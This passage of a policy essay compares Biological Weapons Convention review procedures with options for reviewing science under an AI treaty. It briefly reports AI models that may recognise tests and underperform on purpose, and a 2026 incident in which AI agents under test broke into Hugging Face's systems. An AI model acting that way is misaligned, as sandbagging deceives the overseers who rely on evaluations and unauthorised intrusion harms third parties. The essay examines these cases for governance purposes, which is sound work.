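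Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, took the chemical treaty as his model. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), part of a series in which Richard Guthrie reports on the meetings, records that in August 2025 he proposed reporting powers based on those of the Scientific Advisory Board. The design that delegates negotiated in 2026 is a hybrid. It has a large Review Group of experts, a smaller Reporting Committee, and temporary working groups for particular questions. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describe what delegates provisionally agreed in February and August:

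| Element | Provisional agreement |
|---|---|
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts, appointed by the Review Conference |
| Independence | Experts act as individuals, not as representatives of governments |
| Reports | The Review Group reports to States Parties every year; the Review Conference gets a five-year compilation |
| Temporary working groups | Set up for a specific time; 60 days' notice of a new group, or less if its members agree |
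| Funding | Compulsory state contributions pay for the committee; temporary groups may also use donations |
| Secretariat | A larger role, with the number of new staff left blank |

Yearly reporting was the main advance of the August session. Some delegations had wanted only the five-yearly Review Conference to consider reports, which would have returned the treaty to its pre-2011 schedule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also singles out the reporting schedule as an issue on which small-group talks produced results.

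Less encouragingly, the draft left the number of staff blank. Delegates reasoned that they could not know how many people the secretariat would need until they had finished the document. But a staff shortage had hampered every review since 2002, and the draft dealt with it last.

Delegates also disagreed in February about what the experts should produce. Some spoke of "factual" reports, apparently meaning short summaries of differing views, while others wanted "substantive" reports with conclusions and recommendations. The same dispute is behind Hart and Trapp's criticism and the 2011 rule that the committee would make no recommendations. An annual report that only summarised discussions could easily repeat the experience of 2012, however good the experts were.

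### What stood in the way

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks, according to the secretariat. In February the figure had risen from about 60% to 75% in a week. But these agreements were all provisional, because under the usual diplomatic practice a government may withdraw its consent to any paragraph if the whole document fails. In August, delegations objected in the formal meeting to wording they had accepted in private consultations. Meyer adjourned early on the first day and told delegates to go home and consider whether they wanted "to be serious".

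Two of the remaining disputes directly concerned scientific advice. One was over whether the experts' reports should require consensus. Some delegations wanted this, although many of them were willing to accept a text that recorded opposing views. That compromise would improve on the 2011 survey, whose agreed findings hid some of the disagreements among scientists. A strict consensus rule would be worse than no rule, because one expert under pressure from their own government could hold up a finding that all the others supported.

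Governments also disagreed about the yearly Meeting of States Parties. Some wanted it to decide on the new mechanisms, while others wanted to keep that power for the Review Conference. If only Review Conferences can act, a warning that experts deliver in 2028 may have to wait until 2032 for a decision, which is a long delay in a fast-moving science. Meyer set both disputes aside in August so that other work could continue.

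The mechanism also faced smaller problems. Nobody had settled what should happen to an expert who concealed a conflict of interest, or whether the government that nominated the expert would share the blame. On 18 August the United States was the only delegation not to join a consensus on wording about geographical and gender balance. Under one plan, the mechanism's chair would draw up the list of committee members before the Review Conference met, but only the Review Conference could create the mechanism and therefore its chair.

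The hardest disputes were mainly about trade, funding and law rather than science. In the long-running dispute over Articles III and X, importing countries wanted to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporting countries wanted to keep the right to refuse. CBW Events calls the related question of sanctions probably the most challenging before the group. The United States objected to letting donors that are not States Parties, such as the European Union, pay into a cooperation fund. Delegates also disagreed about whether verification measures had to be legally binding. Some governments insist that the science and cooperation mechanisms should have equal standing, so negotiators wrote the two texts to mirror each other. As a result, a dispute over export licences can delay the science mechanism.

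Guthrie reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft, and names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. The August record also includes American objections on several points and Indian amendments on others, though his account may be fair as a description of the whole process. He also noticed that delegations had lost experience. Various organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works before the 2022 conference, but foreign ministries move their staff every few years, and by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of delegates had been through that training.

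Without a mechanism, scientists continued to reach delegates on the margins of the official programme, as the organisers of the London workshop had done over lunch in 2006. UNODA lists a briefing on 20 August 2026 by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, scheduled for 45 minutes before the day's negotiations. Its organisers stated that advanced AI was beginning to lower the tacit knowledge and planning barriers to misusing biology. The 2011 committee had left the question of tacit knowledge open. Staff of AI developers were now helping to answer it for governments, which had no expert panel of their own to check what they heard. On the same day, the UN's disarmament research institute and the treaty's secretariat brought in members of other advisory bodies, including the OPCW's board, to discuss how to design such a body (UNIDIR, 2026).

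Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie wrote afterwards that he doubted many governments would pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates were privately wondering about a different forum, and he suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so governments could set up scientific advice under it without balancing that against trade and aid.

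The Working Group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

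## Adapting the procedure to an AI agreement

The BWC's members have spent fifteen years trying to add scientific review to an existing treaty. Governments drafting an AI agreement could include it from the start. They would have to decide who commissions the review, who the reviewers are, what information they may see, how often they report, whether they make recommendations, and who must respond.

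*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares AI agreements with five arrangements for controlling dangerous technology, covering nuclear material, nuclear missiles, chemical weapons, arms exports and biological weapons. It describes each one's purpose, powers and governance, along with a case of suspected violation. The paper mentions that BWC Review Conferences consider new science, but it doesn't cite the 2011 survey or examine how anyone carried out such a review. It recommends that an AI agreement have its own technical staff to interpret tests of AI models, interview experts about coming advances and look for new ways to detect violations. The documented comparison is therefore with the BWC and its reviews in general, and applying the 2011 procedure to AI extends it.

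### Two kinds of rule

The National Research Council observed that the right procedure depends on what governments want from a review. For AI, the right procedure depends largely on how the agreement defines what it bans.

If an AI agreement defines what it bans by purpose, as the BWC does, reviewers must check whether its wording covers new work. Suppose a treaty prohibited weapons that attack people without a human decision, and engineers then built one that picks a hundred targets for an officer to approve with one click. The wording would not be out of date, but reviewers would have to judge whether the click counts as a decision. They would need lawyers and soldiers as well as computer scientists to do so.

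Governments may soon write a text of this kind. On 21 November 2026 they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, but a review clause would be useful either way.

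A numerical limit needs a different kind of review. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban AI systems developed with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and make states regulate those developed with more than 10^21. The amount of computing used is a rough proxy for what a system can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the cap weakens even if everyone obeys it. The draft would therefore have the parties meet at least once a year to review the cap.

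Five years between reviews would be too long. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After five years, a cap of 10^24 would allow what 32 times as much computing would have allowed at the start, and governments would have to cut the cap to about 3 × 10^22 to hold ability at the original level. The true rate is uncertain, and estimating it would be the reviewers' main task.

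Reviewers would also have to check the draft's wording. Miotti defines an operation as a 32-bit one, but developers train large models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Under a literal reading, most of that work would not count toward the cap. The cap also leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions after training. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts created by the UN General Assembly, names this as one driver of recent progress. The draft separately bans "human-level" AI regardless of how much computing it uses, so reviewers would have to decide whether a given system was human-level.

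### Who commissions the review

The academies volunteered to carry out the 2011 review, which protected it from political interference, but its funding was not secure and governments had no obligation to consider it. Volunteers reviewing AI would also have no right to information that companies keep private.

Two existing AI reviews began with governments instead. The International AI Safety Report grew out of Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its second full edition came out in February 2026 as a numbered report of Britain's science and technology department. The UN General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025. Neither review is part of a treaty, so neither is responsible for checking a treaty's terms.

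| Choice | 2011 BWC survey | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Science academies | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Who writes it | Committee of ten | More than 90 named contributors | 40 experts with three-year terms |
| How often | Once, for a five-yearly conference | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Yearly, with briefs in between |
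| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |
| Latest output | The survey itself | February 2026 edition | Brief on building AI capacity, November 2026 |

The two AI reviews are not independent checks on each other. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists at least three other panel members as contributors, and the panel cites it for several of its main claims.

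Official backing has not solved the funding problem either. The panel says it could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The parties to an AI treaty would do better to commission the review and pay for it through compulsory contributions, while leaving the findings to the scientists. The OPCW came close to this when it asked the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry to run workshops for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

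### Who sits on it

A committee of ten can argue over a text line by line until everyone agrees, but it is too small to represent the world. The 2011 committee had nobody from Russia, India or the Middle East. The UN panel has members from all three, and two each from the United States and China. Its size makes unanimity harder, so it claims only "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This looser rule suits AI, where experts disagree about fundamentals, as long as the report sets out their disagreements.

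Whether to include company scientists is a harder question. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so excluding their staff would leave out many of the people who know the newest systems. But including them would let companies help judge rules meant to restrain them. Tony Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

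A possible solution is to follow the Beijing workshop, where most speakers did not sit on the committee that wrote the findings. In an AI review, company scientists could present evidence and answer questions without voting on the conclusions. The separation would have to be stricter than in 2011, when some speakers were also on the committee.

Governments also disagree about their own role. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a modest link between governments and the UN panel and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution that created the panel didn't specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, all member governments meet to decide the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. An AI treaty should settle such rules before anyone is appointed, while nobody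 knows whom they will affect.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI institution might reserve seats for the leading AI powers. They cite the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, where 13 of 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. Reserved seats could help keep powerful states in the agreement, but they are better suited to the political body that receives the review, because experts who hold a seat on behalf of a country will find it hard to contradict its government.

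### What the reviewers may see

The 2010 speakers drew largely on open research, which other scientists could read and try to repeat. The National Research Council said that academies and scientific unions could offer contact with leading researchers, journals and "some access to industry". An AI review would need more than that, because leading companies hold stronger models than they release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The companies also design most of the safety tests and set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a model. Reviewers who relied on public evidence could therefore miss the systems that an agreement was meant to control.

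Even with access, test results may mislead. Unlike a germ, an AI model may recognise a test and do worse on purpose, or it may do well because it memorised the answers in training. The panel describes methods of checking a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than ordinary users have.

Companies and governments have serious reasons to refuse reviewers access to unreleased models. A copy of a powerful model is worth stealing, and details of how it was built are valuable to competitors. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected the BWC verification protocol in 2001 partly because of concern over proprietary information. A small team of vetted testers could examine unreleased models on the developer's premises and give the wider committee only the results, such as whether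 a model had exceeded an agreed danger level. The other reviewers would then have to trust the testers, so governments would need to agree on who the testers were.

An incident in 2026 shows how much reviewers currently depend on voluntary access. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published a report in August, which the UN panel cited in its brief the next month. The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, much as the 2011 committee did, so it would have had far less to assess if nobody had given investigators access.

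### How often it reports

The Beijing workshop took place 13 months before the conference it was meant to inform. On that schedule, a workshop for an AI conference in December 2026 would have met in early November 2025. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve every environment, but the best AI models scored under 1%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

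The later stages of the 2011 calendar would not have fixed this. A staff summary in April 2026 could have reported the score of under 1%, and a full survey last checked in October would have missed the November results. Delegates could have arrived in December believing that AI models failed almost completely at a task they had largely mastered. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, and the gap between the two November scores shows how much a result depends on the setup. But a treaty review would have to rely on similar measurements, which would go out of date just as quickly.

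The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, the tasks would become roughly four to nine times longer between the workshop and the conference. Over five years, they would become about 380 times longer even at the slower rate.

The UN panel works much faster than the 2011 committee did. It first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Governments discussed the report in Geneva the following week. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The panel can also issue briefs on single topics. It published one on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September. Global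 Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprinted UN News story, dates the break-in to between May and July. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* lists another brief under 20 November.

This speed leaves less time for checking. The panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version", and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review. An AI treaty could reserve slow, careful review for definitions and measurement methods, and have a small team apply those methods to the newest models a few weeks before each conference.

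### Whether it recommends, and who must respond

The 2011 review had a rule against making recommendations, which gives governments less reason to attack the evidence. The General Assembly has set a similar rule for the UN panel on AI, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

But a report's choice of subject and emphasis can steer readers even if it makes no recommendations. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the September brief treated the break-in mainly as a failure to give AI agents the right goals. In their view, the agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal and weak restraints, so the fault lay with the company that built and deployed them. They argue that existing liability law gives governments grounds to act without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

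Their criticism is partly fair. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". The brief also discussed liability, along with the difficulty of proving causation and of covering losses too large for one firm. But the panel described how developers train agents as the graver concern, and one of its members came close to making a recommendation by saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

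If the agreement set a numerical cap, the rule would defeat the purpose of the review, because governments would want to know whether the cap was still right and reviewers could not propose a better one. Reviewers could avoid this problem by making a conditional finding. For example, they could state that keeping AI ability at the level allowed when the treaty was signed would now require a cap of 3 × 10^22, and leave governments to decide whether they still wanted that level.

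No government had to respond to the 2011 survey, and this is the feature least worth copying. The UN panel has the same weakness, because it presents its yearly report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum that will next meet in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University. The General Assembly also barred the panel from military subjects, so negotiators in the autonomous weapons talks would need a different group of reviewers.

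Miotti does more to connect evidence with decisions. The yearly conference would discuss changes to the cap, and a new international agency would be responsible for making them. But states would commit only to negotiate "in good faith" to create that agency, and until they succeeded, it would be unclear who could change the cap.

The voting rule matters as much as the timetable. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that decides by consensus. Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, if one state demands a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could similarly let the reviewers' updated cap take effect after a few months unless a large majority rejected it. A single state could then no longer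 preserve an outdated limit by refusing to agree. However, governments would care far more about who the reviewers were, and those scientists would face more pressure.

### Is the BWC the wrong model?

Critics of the analogy can cite the BWC's record to argue that AI negotiators should ignore it and study treaties with inspectors instead. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1973 to 1991, including almost all of the treaty's first sixteen years in force. Wasil and colleagues put its workforce at more than 50,000 and note that the outside world learned its scope from defectors. They blame the lack of verification and conclude that an AI agreement will need inspections and monitoring. Even an excellent survey of published biology would not have found the programme.

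This is a strong argument against copying the treaty but a weaker one against copying its review method. Chemists first used the method for the chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors, so it does not depend on the BWC's institutions. An AI agreement could likewise use inspectors to check whether states are obeying the rules and workshops of outside scientists to check whether the rules still make sense, since a treaty can fail on either count. An AI review could also list roadblocks for later reviewers to watch, as the 2011 committee did, preferably with a test for when each has been overcome.

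A better objection is that the most powerful AI depends on a few suppliers, whereas the 2011 committee described a science spreading to ever more laboratories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that single companies hold 80% or more of the market at several steps in making advanced chips, and that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. In this respect AI looks more like nuclear technology, with large facilities that inspectors can find and count.

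AI resembles biology again once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. An AI review would have to follow both the few leading companies and the much larger number of people using published models, and estimate how long an ability takes to pass from the companies to those users. The 2011 method relied on open evidence gathered from many countries, so it would work well for published models and badly for those that companies keep private.
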